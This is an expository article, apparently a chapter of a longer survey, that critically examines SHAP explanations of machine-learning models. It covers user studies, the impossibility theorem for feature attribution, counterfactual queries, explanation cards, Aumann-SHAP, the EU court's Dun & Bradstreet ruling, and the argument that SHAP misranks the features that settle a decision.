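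Counting blank fields could have caught that fault without SHAP, but not a third problem, in which a feature marking a heart procedure called atrial fibrillation ablation gradually went from helping the predictions to harming them. The records were correct, but new technology and staffing had changed how long the procedure took. SHAP was useful here because it narrowed the researchers' search among 2,185 features. The method needs the true outcomes, so it can only find faults in past predictions, and a surgeon can't use it to check today's.

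### Agreement with intuition

Lundberg and Lee tested SHAP against human judgement with the two small games described earlier. They asked 30 people to divide the sickness score between fever and cough, and 52 people to divide the three men's profit. In both games, the most common answer was the Shapley division. The results from LIME and DeepLIFT matched the respondents' answers less closely.

Lundberg and colleagues later asked 33 people to explain twelve cases from four simple sickness scores based on fever, cough and headache. The Shapley-based methods matched the consensus answer in all twelve. An older method for trees did not, because it gives more credit to questions near the bottom of the tree.

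But these cases hardly test the Shapley value. The headache never affected the score, and fever and cough were always interchangeable. If nobody in the healthy comparison group has any symptoms, someone could get all twelve answers by dividing the score equally among the symptoms that are present and matter. The same rule gives the most common answer in the 2017 sickness game. Only the example of the three men distinguishes this rule from the Shapley value, since an equal split would give A and B $2.50 each instead of $3 and $2.

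The respondents also knew the whole rule that produced each score and could easily see what the score would be without a given symptom or player. In a model with 2,000 trees and correlated features, people have no intuitive answer to compare with SHAP's, and someone must first choose a value function and background data. The surveys show that many people find Shapley's division natural when they already understand the game, but not that people can learn how an unfamiliar model works from its SHAP values.

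### Do people make better decisions?

Professionals often say they like SHAP explanations. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports combining SHAP with text from a language model increased their trust in predictions about heartbeats. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* found a correlation of 0.456 between how much nurses used SHAP explanations of their schedules and how satisfied they were. But satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look at the explanations, and nobody tested whether the nurses understood them. We can't tell from either result whether anyone made better decisions.

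*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) measured decisions directly. In the study, 37 participants made 3,735 reviews of cases from five data sets, covering card fraud, two kinds of credit risk, income and the health of pregnant women. For each case, the reviewer saw a model's risk score and the case's data, then chose "risk" or "no risk". Some reviews also included an explanation, made up of a bar chart of the four largest SHAP values and short sentences based on them. Each explanation came from one of eight versions of SHAP, assigned at random, and reviewers were not told which one they were seeing.

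The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are compared with having no explanation, and clarity with the average explanation. The last column shows how often the explanation ranked the right feature first, using a long KernelSHAP run for the same version as the reference.

| How the version fills in absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Right top feature |
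|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 90% |
| Averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 83% |
| Random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 86% |
| Interventional, drawn together | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 80% |
| Interventional, drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 82% |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 63% |
| Similar cases with a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 53% |
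| Only cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 90% |

No version reliably improved accuracy. Explanations didn't save time either, and the median review took 16% longer with zeros as the baseline. Confidence rose, most clearly in the three versions with odds ratios of about 1.5 or more. If a reviewer would otherwise report strong confidence in half of their decisions, an odds ratio of 1.58 raises that to 61%. The increase was small and uncertain for interventional SHAP with values drawn together, the version closest to what the popular shap package computes, although the paper's abstract describes the increase as consistent.

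Common quality measures, such as how quickly the prediction changes when the top features are removed, did not predict which explanations people found clear. The version that concentrated its attributions on the fewest features was among the most confusing.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. That is plausible, but greater confidence with the same accuracy could also mean that reviewers had been underconfident. A more direct test would measure how often people switch to a wrong suggestion. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) used a design suited to this test, in which participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion with its explanation, and then chose again.

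The accuracy estimates are also imprecise. The highest odds ratio, 1.19, has a standard error of 0.23, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.7. If reviewers were right 70% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with an explanation could be anywhere from about 65% to 80%. The study found no benefit, but its results don't rule out a useful one. Only five of the participants were professional fraud analysts.

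A neural network trained to imitate each version of SHAP produced the explanations in a single step, so they were approximations. The network was least accurate for the two versions that raised confidence the most. For conditional SHAP, it ranked the wrong feature first in more than a third of cases. The accuracy results for those versions may therefore understate how well exact SHAP values would work. The confidence results show that explanations can reassure people even when they are often wrong about the most important feature.

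### When explanations have helped

Controlled experiments have found benefits from other kinds of explanation. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people tried to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. They were right 50.2% of the time without help and 63.8% of the time with written explanations from a model trained to improve human decisions. With five other kinds of explanation, they were right between 51.2% and 55.2% of the time. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found, in an experiment with 48 people, that explanations using formal definitions of fairness led to fairer parole decisions.

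*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests why results vary. It reanalysed two experiments and found that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts but did little to help them judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations contained little useful information that people didn't already have. The same may be true of the fraud reviewers, who could look up every feature's value and compare it with other cases.

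In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2013 experiment, Shapley-based explanations helped students predict a model's outputs. A fraud reviewer has a different task, judging whether the model is right, and someone can predict a model's outputs perfectly without knowing whether they are correct.

### Taking a contribution as advice

People who receive a SHAP chart often want to know what would happen if something changed. The heart specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* mostly found SHAP excellent for a quick overview. Eight of them wanted to combine it with other explanations, such as counterfactuals, which show how a different input would change the prediction.

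*Explanation Navigator* studied what people do with only a SHAP chart, through interviews with nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. All nine could tell from Alex's chart which features mattered most and whether each had raised or lowered the score. But four also took a feature's contribution as evidence of what would happen if its value changed, and three treated the chart as advice on how to get a better score. One said of three features with negative contributions that "their values were low and we need to increase them".

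A negative bar doesn't support this conclusion, as the next section proves. In the lender's chart, for example, missed payments have a negative bar, but missing more payments would lower the score further.

The interviewees then saw the SHAP chart alongside two other kinds of explanation. The three together contained all the answers, but many interviewees still relied on whichever one they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm what they already believed.

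Nine interviews can show that a misreading occurs, but not how common it is. A follow-up experiment measured this with 316 people, half of whom used SHAP charts. Some test questions could be answered from the chart. For others, such as what the applicant should change, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". One group saw only charts with a short note on what they showed. The second group could also question a chatbot, which pointed out when the chart couldn't answer a question. The third group's chatbot did the same, then supplied an explanation that could answer it. Nobody had the chatbot during the test.

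| Help before the test | Correct when the chart had the answer | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Short note only | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot that explained the chart's limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chatbot that also supplied another explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% |

Scores rose on the questions people could answer from the chart. They would have fallen if the chatbots had only taught people to answer "cannot tell" more often. However, the chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study and the first group spent only 10, so some of the improvement may come from the extra practice. Even with the most help, people misjudged about a third of the questions they couldn't answer from the chart.

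### Explanation cards

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue that whoever supplies an explanation should state which interpretations of it are valid. In their example, a model assesses a 43-year-old patient for heart disease, and the SHAP value for age is −0.22. The doctor might draw three conclusions from this value and a dependence plot of other patients.

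- Stability: similar patients have similar SHAP values for age.
- Extrapolation: a 53-year-old in the plot has a value of zero, so this patient's predicted risk would be higher if they were older.
- Monotonicity: the values in the plot rise with age, so the predicted risk rises with age.

All three can be false. In one random forest, SHAP values for age were positive for some patients and negative for others of nearly the same age. In another model, the values rose with age even though increasing a patient's age lowered the prediction. This can happen because changing the age may also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and the plot for age doesn't show those changes.

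Extrapolation and monotonicity are safe if the model is additive, that is, a sum of separate functions of each feature. Few models are additive everywhere, but many may be nearly so for a group of similar patients. Günther and colleagues prove a bound for this case. Suppose that each feature's SHAP value has an average variance of at most ε among patients in the group who have the same value of that feature. Then an additive model can match the original with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features. The guarantee is weak when there are many features. With ten features and SHAP values that typically vary by 0.02, the bound allows a typical error of 0.2, nearly as large as the patient's whole SHAP value for age.

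The card therefore checks the model directly. It takes the 50 patients most similar to this one, changes only each patient's age, and records how the prediction changes. Two dotted lines on the plot mark the largest and smallest changes. If the lines are close together and follow the SHAP values, the doctor can use the plot to judge roughly how age affects the prediction. If they are far apart, the card includes a warning against doing so.

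This division of labour is sensible because the supplier can run the model thousands of times and the doctor usually can't. But the dotted lines only cover the patients tested, who may not be very similar. In the example card, they range in age from 29 to 62 and in cholesterol from 157 to 325. Changing a patient's age alone can also create off-distribution inputs.

Günther and colleagues haven't yet tested the cards on users. The cards might help, since explaining a chart's limits helped in the chatbot experiment. But the group with only a short written note still did badly, so a printed card may help less than a conversation that responds to a person's questions.

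They also argue that the cards could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their output. Those rules take effect in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, and the technical standards are still in development.

If a doctor only wants to know how age affects this patient's prediction, the supplier can simply plot the model's output for this patient at different ages, without using SHAP values.

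## Whether a SHAP value predicts the effect of changing a feature

In the rejected applicant's chart, income and missed payments both have negative bars, although more income would raise the score and more missed payments would lower it. Someone who wants advice on what to change needs the counterfactual effect rather than the SHAP value. The counterfactual effect is how the model's output would change if one feature of this input changed and the others stayed the same.

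For a model with a single feature, the SHAP value is f(x) − E[f(X)], the output for this input minus the average output over the background data. The effect of changing the feature from x to x′ is f(x′) − f(x), which doesn't depend on the background data. Suppose the background values are spread evenly between −1 and 1.

- If f(x) = x and the input is 0, the output and the average output are both 0, so the SHAP value is 0. But the slope is 1, and moving x to 0.5 raises the output by 0.5.
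- If f(x) = 1 − x² and the input is 0.5, the output is 0.75. The average output is 2/3, because x² averages 1/3, so the SHAP value is about +0.083. But the slope is −1, and moving x to 0.6 lowers the output to 0.64.

A value of zero therefore doesn't mean the model ignores the feature, and a positive value doesn't mean more of the feature would raise the output. In the lender's linear model, too, an applicant with exactly the average income gets a SHAP value of zero for income, although every extra thousand dollars would add half a point.

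Researchers have also read SHAP values as effects, as the credit card applicants in the last section did. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of who may take part in cancer trials. The study concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio of the overall survival", a measure of the patients' risk of dying. That doesn't follow, because a criterion that raises the ratio in some coalitions and lowers it in others can also have a Shapley value of zero.

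### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond a few unusual curves. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. Here μ is the distribution of the background data, and Φ(f, μ, x)ⱼ is the attribution of feature j.

- Completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from μ. This is the efficiency axiom applied to a prediction.
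- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's attribution is the one it would get if its own function were the whole model.

For a model of that kind, linearity reduces the problem to one feature at a time, and completeness then fixes feature j's attribution at fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]. Interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have these two properties. Bilodeau and colleagues leave conditional SHAP to future work, although it gives the same values as the interventional version when the features are independent.

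The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and at least one background data point, such as a past applicant with a very different income, must lie outside the neighbourhood of interest. Second, for any behaviour near x that the reader hopes to recognise, the class of possible models must include models that behave that way near x and continue in straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks built from functions like max(0, z) can represent any continuous function made of straight pieces, so they qualify if the behaviour near x also consists of straight pieces.

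Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an explanation as a statistical test. The reader has two hypotheses about the model near x, for example that the output rises with income and that it falls. A test is any rule that takes the attributions and returns a probability of choosing "falls". The rule may be as clever as the reader likes and may involve tossing a coin. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the models that rise in the specified way, and its sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all those that fall in the specified way. The theorem states that for any such test,

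specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the explanation and tosses a fair coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5 each, which already reaches this limit.

The proof constructs two models that have the same attributions but respond in opposite ways to a small change in a feature. Suppose a lender scores people on income alone, and every background applicant earns $65,000. Models A and B both give 30 points to an applicant who earns $40,000. Between $35,000 and $45,000, A adds one point for every extra $1,000 and B subtracts one, so at $45,000 A gives 35 points and B gives 25. Above $45,000, the score in each model rises in a straight line to 40 points at $65,000. The SHAP value of income for this applicant is therefore 30 − 40 = −10 in both models. A small raise would help the applicant under A and hurt under B, but the applicant can't tell from the score and the SHAP value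 which model the lender uses.

If B's line ended at 20 instead of 40, the SHAP value would change from −10 to +10, but no score between 35 and 45 would change. With more varied background data, tilting the line shifts the average output, which also changes the SHAP value without changing those scores. Any SHAP value is therefore compatible with any behaviour near x.

Let r be the probability that the reader answers "falls" after seeing −10. The reader is then right about A with probability 1 − r and right about B with probability r. Specificity therefore can't exceed 1 − r and sensitivity can't exceed r, so their sum can't exceed 1.

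"No better than random guessing" is therefore a claim about what is guaranteed, and doesn't mean that people who read SHAP values are right half the time. Sensitivity measures only the worst case, so a rule that gave the correct answer for every model except B would have a sensitivity of zero.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks, and its limit holds for both. In recourse, or advising someone how to get a better result, the reader must decide whether the output is higher on average just above the feature's current value or just below it. In the search for spurious features, the reader must decide whether the output responds to a feature that should not matter, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The gradient, which is the model's slope at x, distinguishes a nearly flat response from a steeper one if the neighbourhood is small enough. SHAP can fail however small the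 neighbourhood is, because distant background data still influence the SHAP value.

### How often the sign is wrong

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied an average over simple models. They took f(x) = axⁿ − x for a fixed power n of at least 2, drew a from a standard normal distribution and explained the output at x = 1. They conclude that the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time if Xⁿ averages between 1/2 and 1 in the background data.

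Suppose n = 2 and the background values are −0.8 and 0.8, equally often. The SHAP value is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. With a = 1, the SHAP value is −0.64 but the slope is +1. The two have opposite signs whenever a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time.

The proof assumes that X averages zero, but the stated result omits this condition and can fail without it. If 60% of the background values are 1 and the rest are 0, the SHAP value becomes 0.4a − 0.4, and for n = 2 the signs disagree only when a is between 0.5 and 1, which happens 15% of the time. The 25% error rate therefore applies to a particular family of curves with particular background data, so it isn't a general estimate of how often SHAP is misleading.

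Bilodeau and colleagues ran the experiments on eight real datasets. Five were tables (the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, proteins in *E. coli* and the age of abalone), and three were collections of small images (handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test examples per network. To find the true effect of a feature, they made 20 copies of the example, changed that feature in each copy by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on them.

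| | Recourse | Spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Whether the output is higher on average above the present value than below it | Whether the output varies more than it does in 80% of comparison cases |
| Rule for reading an attribution | Advise an increase if the attribution exceeds a threshold | Call the output sensitive if the attribution's size exceeds a threshold |
| Thresholds tried | 40 | 40 |

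They plotted the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms at every threshold. SHAP and Integrated Gradients stayed close to the line for random guessing in almost every case. On some tables, the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input) did much better. On images, every method performed close to random guessing. Neighbourhoods between 1% and 50% of a feature's range gave similar results.

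The recourse results are weaker evidence than they look, because the rule ignores whether a feature's value is above or below average. The rejected applicant has a bar of −10 for income, so with a threshold of zero, following the rule would mean earning less. Higher incomes always help in the lender's linear model, yet the rule gets the direction wrong for everyone with a below-average income and right for everyone above the average. If equal numbers of people lie on each side of the average, the rule does no better than chance, even though SHAP describes the model perfectly. This may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's lowest value instead of its average. No example lies below the lowest value, so with this baseline the sign of the attribution matches the sign of the slope for a linear model.

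The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every possible rule, including one that takes the average into account. The task of finding spurious features is also a fairer test, because it uses only the size of the attribution. For images, though, the software estimated SHAP values by hiding groups of pixels together, while the tasks concerned single pixels. Some of the failure on images may therefore come from the approximation.

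### Does the theorem matter for ordinary models?

A defender of SHAP can reply that lenders don't use models like B, in which a raise hurts until an income of 45 and helps afterwards. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that there are uncountably many counterexamples for every pair of behaviours, but that doesn't establish how often training produces one. To rule out B, though, the defender has to know something about the model, or about how such models usually behave, that the SHAP value didn't supply.

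Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make this dependence on prior knowledge precise in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They start with all the models the reader considers possible and keep those that match the prediction. An explanation is informative if also requiring the models to match it reduces the number of ways they could classify a random sample of other inputs, for at least some samples. By this definition, interventional SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the reader knows that the tree has only a few levels. In the first case, the values remain uninformative even if the reader sees more explanations, as long as the number is finite.

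Even if each of the lender's 2,000 trees is shallow, the model may not count as simple, because the sum of the trees can behave like one very deep tree. The gradient is similarly uninformative for differentiable functions in general, because it gives the slope at x but not how far from x that slope holds. It becomes informative when the function's slopes and curvature are small.

The theorem does not cover linear models, as Bilodeau and colleagues note. In a linear model, a reader who knows a feature's average can calculate its coefficient from the SHAP value. The applicant's income is $20,000 below average and has a SHAP value of −10, so the coefficient is −10/−20 = 0.5 points per thousand dollars. This works unless an applicant's income is exactly average, because the SHAP value is then zero whatever the coefficient.

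The exception doesn't extend to models that add up one curve per feature, because models A and B are of that kind. But for these models, subtracting a feature's SHAP values in two explanations can give the effect of changing that feature, which a single explanation can't. With f(x) = 1 − x², the SHAP value is about +0.083 at 0.5 and −0.027 at 0.6. The difference of −0.11 is exactly the effect of moving from 0.5 to 0.6, because the average output appears in both values and cancels. When features interact, the difference may not equal the effect.

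Another defence is that SHAP was meant to divide a prediction, not to forecast the effect of a change. Sarpong and Commey draw this distinction and call confusing the two a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses. The defence is correct about the theorem, which doesn't make −10 the wrong share for the applicant's income. The name "interventional SHAP" makes the confusion easy, since the method does change inputs directly. But it replaces background applicants' values with this applicant's, while someone seeking advice wants to know what would happen if this applicant's own values changed.

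The choice of background data can bring a feature's SHAP value closer to the effect of changing that feature. If the only background case is a copy of the applicant with an income of 90, and that copy scores 40 while the applicant scores 15, the SHAP value of income is 15 − 40 = −25, and the other features get zero. Changing the applicant's income to 90 would then add exactly 25 points. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, SHAP values calculated against counterfactual cases match a count of how often each feature changes in those cases. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, 2024) uses Shapley values to choose among the edits that other programs propose. In tests with four datasets and twelve models, 26–45% of the original edits were enough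 for the same effect. Both approaches need another method to find the counterfactual cases first.

### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can run the model can change a feature and see the new output. The lender's formula gives the following results for the rejected applicant.

| Change | New score | Loan? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | No |
| No missed payments | 35 | No |
| Debt of 0 | 30 | No |
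| Income of 90 | 40 | Yes |
| No missed payments and a debt of 10 | 40 | Yes |

Missed payments have the longest bar in the SHAP chart, but removing them all would not be enough to get the loan. A higher income alone could be enough, although income has a shorter bar.

When the model is a black box, the difficulty is knowing how many queries are enough. Bilodeau and colleagues give an answer for models whose output can't change faster than a known rate L. Suppose the reader wants to know whether the output rises by at least ε anywhere within a distance δ of the present value. If it does, it must also be above its present level at nearby points, because it can't drop back instantly. Each random query therefore has a chance of about 2ε/(Lδ) of landing on one of these points, and n queries find the rise with probability

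1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

If the output never rises, the test never reports a rise. (The formula is slightly optimistic. If the rise occurs at the very end of the range, only the points on one side of it count, and the chance per query is half as large.)

Suppose the lender's score can change by at most one point per thousand dollars, and an applicant asks whether up to 10 thousand more in income could add 2 points. Even if the score gains 2 points only at the end of that range, querying the model at a random income within it has a 20% chance of showing an increase, and 20 such queries would all miss it only about 1% of the time. Three evenly spaced queries would always find it. SHAP has no such guarantee, because the impossibility theorem holds even when the reader knows a limit on how fast the output can change.

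The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels covered by a watermark and ask whether changing them by up to 5% could move the output by more than 1%. With L = 1, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect such an effect roughly nine times out of ten. By the same formula, 20 pixels would require about 200 million queries. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, without further knowledge of the model, no other way of choosing queries can do much better in the worst case.

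A correct answer to one query can still be poor advice. In their work on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000. A bank turns down her loan application and tells her that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough. She plans to raise her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year to reach that balance by 34. She is assuming that being two years older and earning more won't cancel the benefit of the savings, and that a balance above $14,000 is at least as good as $14,000. Both assumptions can be wrong in a complicated model, and she has no way to check them.

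Günther and colleagues want the bank to state the range in which its advice holds. They construct a card for a decision tree trained on German credit data, with the advice that an applicant open a savings account and save 100 marks. According to the card, the advice still holds if the applicant saves more, as long as they don't open a checking account, but a change in their job or number of dependants could alter the decision. The bank can't learn from its model whether changing one feature will change others in real life, for example whether a new job that pays more will also mean a move and more debt.

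### Dividing a change that is already known

Once someone has found a change that reverses a decision, they may want to know how much each part of the change contributed. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) takes two inputs, such as a rejected application and an altered version that the model approves, and divides the difference between their outputs among the features that changed. Other software has to find the altered version.

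An ordinary Shapley calculation can also divide this difference, and it splits each joint effect equally among the features involved. Belahcen and Mussard object that this ignores what happens between the two endpoints. In their example, the model is f = x₁x₂² + x₃ and every feature moves from 0 to 1. The joint effect of x₁ and x₂ is 1, so the ordinary calculation gives each 1/2.

Aumann-SHAP cuts each feature's move into m small steps and treats every step as a player. It calculates the Shapley values of the steps and adds up those that belong to the same feature. With m = 2, the steps can come in six orders, and x₁'s share of the joint effect averages 5/12. With ten steps per feature, the shares are 0.35 and 0.65. As the steps get smaller, they approach 1/3 and 2/3, which are also the results of moving both features together at the same pace and adding up each one's contribution along the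 way:

∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3 for x₁, and ∫₀¹ 2t² dt = 2/3 for x₂.

These shares depend on the assumption that both features move at the same pace. If x₁ moved all the way first, x₂ would produce the whole joint effect. Belahcen and Mussard's claim that these shares are the ground truth and the equal split is biased is therefore too strong. The assumption is also hard to apply to features with no halfway value, such as having a checking account. For these features, the method blends the outputs at the two ends. If every feature in a joint effect has no halfway value, the blend makes the split equal again.

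In tests on German credit data, Aumann-SHAP ranked the changed features differently from the equal split for 17 of 138 applicants (12.3%). For one applicant, the checking account's share of a 0.657 gain in the predicted chance of being creditworthy was 0.333 under the equal split and 0.439 under Aumann-SHAP, while credit history's share fell from 0.177 to 0.093. In another test, researchers changed the pixels of a handwritten 1 one at a time to match a 7. The network classifying the image gave "7" a probability of at least 50% after four changes in the order set by Aumann-SHAP, five in the order set by the equal split, and 14 when the pixels with the largest differences came first. Most of the benefit therefore came from using Shapley values, not from choosing Aumann-SHAP over the equal split, though the test used only one pair of images.

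The heart disease example shows that a feature's share of a known change still isn't advice about whether to change that feature. Cholesterol rises from 240 in a healthy patient's record to 258 in a sick patient's. The equal split gives cholesterol +0.0034 of a joint effect with two other measurements, and Aumann-SHAP gives it −0.0044. Belahcen and Mussard call the positive value a sign error and infer that lowering cholesterol would suppress the interaction that drives the prediction towards disease. But a negative share for a rise in cholesterol would, if anything, suggest the opposite. The whole joint effect is only about 0.01, and it excludes cholesterol's effect on its own. A doctor would have to run the model with lower cholesterol to find out how the prediction changes.

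### What the EU's highest court said

European law is also relevant to whether people should learn how different data would have changed a decision. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her creditworthiness too low. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court asked what that means in practice.

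The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment of 27 February 2025 is slightly more cautious than its press release. In the press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court says that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. In the judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it says that the Austrian court could, among other things, find such information sufficiently transparent and intelligible. Providing this counterfactual information is therefore one acceptable option, not a general duty, and the formal ruling at the end of the judgment doesn't mention it. The ruling requires a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

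The Court also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement. The explanation is meant to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. A SHAP chart could help describe how the lender used the applicant's data, but it can't provide the counterfactual information the Court mentions. The lender would have to rerun its model to get that information, and could then tell the applicant that an income of 90, with the same debt and payment record, would have led to a loan.

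## Whether SHAP ranks the features that settle a decision

The rejected applicant might ask which facts were enough to rule out a loan. Under the lender's formula, anyone with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores at most 35, so those two facts settle the refusal. An income of 40 and two missed payments also settle it, because the score can't exceed 30. The income alone doesn't settle it, since someone with that income, no debt and no missed payments would score 50. The debt and missed payments together don't settle it either, because someone with an income of 90 would still get the loan.

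A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Formally, S is sufficient for the input x if f(z) = f(x) for every possible input z with z_S = x_S. A sufficient set is minimal, and is called an abductive explanation, if removing any feature would make it insufficient. One prediction can have several minimal sets of different sizes. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of them and irrelevant otherwise. All three of the applicant's features are relevant. Only income belongs to both minimal sets, but SHAP gives missed payments the longest bar.

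### An irrelevant feature with a SHAP value

SHAP can also give credit to a feature that belongs to no smallest sufficient set. Take the model f = x₁ OR x₂, which returns 1 if at least one of two independent fair bits is 1, and the input (1, 0). Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees an output of 1, while fixing x₂ at 0 guarantees nothing. The only smallest sufficient set is therefore x₁ alone, and x₂ is irrelevant. SHAP starts from these expected outputs:

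| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 3/4 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 0 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 |

x₁ adds 1/4 if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.375. x₂ takes away 1/4 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second, so its SHAP value is −0.125. Because the bits are independent, interventional and conditional SHAP agree, and the calculation involves no sampling error.

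### The argument against SHAP

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) conclude from such cases that Shapley values are the wrong tool for explaining predictions. Their argument has three premises.

1. A SHAP value measures a feature's importance for the prediction, and zero means no importance.
2. An irrelevant feature has no importance for the prediction, and a relevant feature has some.
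3. For some models and inputs, exact SHAP values are zero for a relevant feature, nonzero for an irrelevant one, or larger for an irrelevant feature than for a relevant one.

Exact SHAP values can therefore mislead people about which features matter. Huang and Marques-Silva support the first premise by quoting Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote in 2010 that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. Marques-Silva and Huang defend the second premise in *Explainability is Not a Game* (2024). They argue that once the features in a smallest sufficient set are fixed, an irrelevant feature can take any value without changing the prediction. They also appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. If explanations could include unnecessary features, a list of every feature would always count as an explanation.

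The third premise can be checked by calculation, and the same article gives an example. A college uses a decision tree to predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The tree predicts one activity for every honours student. For other students, it predicts four for arts students from non-urban households, seven for arts students from urban households, and none for science or humanities students. The student in question is an honours student from an urban household who studies science. Her honours status alone guarantees a prediction of one.

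A second tree is the same except that it predicts two and three activities for the arts students instead of four and seven. If all combinations of features are equally likely, the SHAP values are as follows.

| Fact about the student | Relevant? | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours student | Yes | 0 | +0.28 |
| Urban household | No | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Studies science | No | −0.50 | −0.22 |

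In the first tree, honours status is the only relevant feature, but its SHAP value is zero and both irrelevant features have nonzero values. In the second, honours status has the largest value, although nothing has changed for any honours student. The calculation explains the change, though Marques-Silva and Huang call the reason for it "inscrutable". The first tree predicts 1.42 activities on average. Learning the honours status first lowers the expected number from 1.42 to 1, while learning it after the field of study raises the number from 0.5 to 1. Across all the orders in which the features can be learned, the increases and decreases cancel exactly. The second tree's average is 0.92, so they no longer cancel.

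### How often the rankings disagree

Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features, at each of their 16 inputs. The table gives the share of functions in which each problem occurs for at least one input. The last column gives an upper limit, calculated from their counts, on the share of all 1,048,576 combinations of function and input in which the problem occurs.

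| Problem | Functions | Combinations, at most |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero value | 99.67% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.90% | 4% |
| A relevant feature has zero and an irrelevant one doesn't | 3.96% | 0.5% |

Most of these functions don't resemble trained models, so Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six public data sets with 6 to 10 yes-or-no features. No relevant feature in these trees had a value of exactly zero, but an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 3% to 59% of inputs, depending on the data set. In three of the six data sets, this happened for more than half of the inputs.

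They then compared the output of the SHAP software with the exact values for the same models. The numbers never matched, and the software put the features in the right order for only 113 of 3,200 inputs, or 3.5%. For more than 70% of inputs, it ordered more than four pairs of features wrongly.

This test is strict, because a tiny sampling error can swap two features with nearly equal values. Better computation would fix such swaps, so this complaint is separate from the argument about relevance.

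### Regression and continuous models

In the student example, the predicted class is averaged as a number. That makes sense for a count of activities but not for classes that are only names, and SHAP users usually explain a class's probability instead. This raises the question of whether the problem disappears for models that predict quantities.

SHAP does not reliably rank the features that settle a decision above those that don't, according to *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026). In one of the paper's examples, a regression tree has two yes-or-no features. It returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1, 1.5 for the input (0, 1) and −0.5 for (0, 0). At (1, 1), x₁ = 1 alone guarantees the output, but x₁ has a SHAP value of zero, while the irrelevant x₂ gets 0.25.

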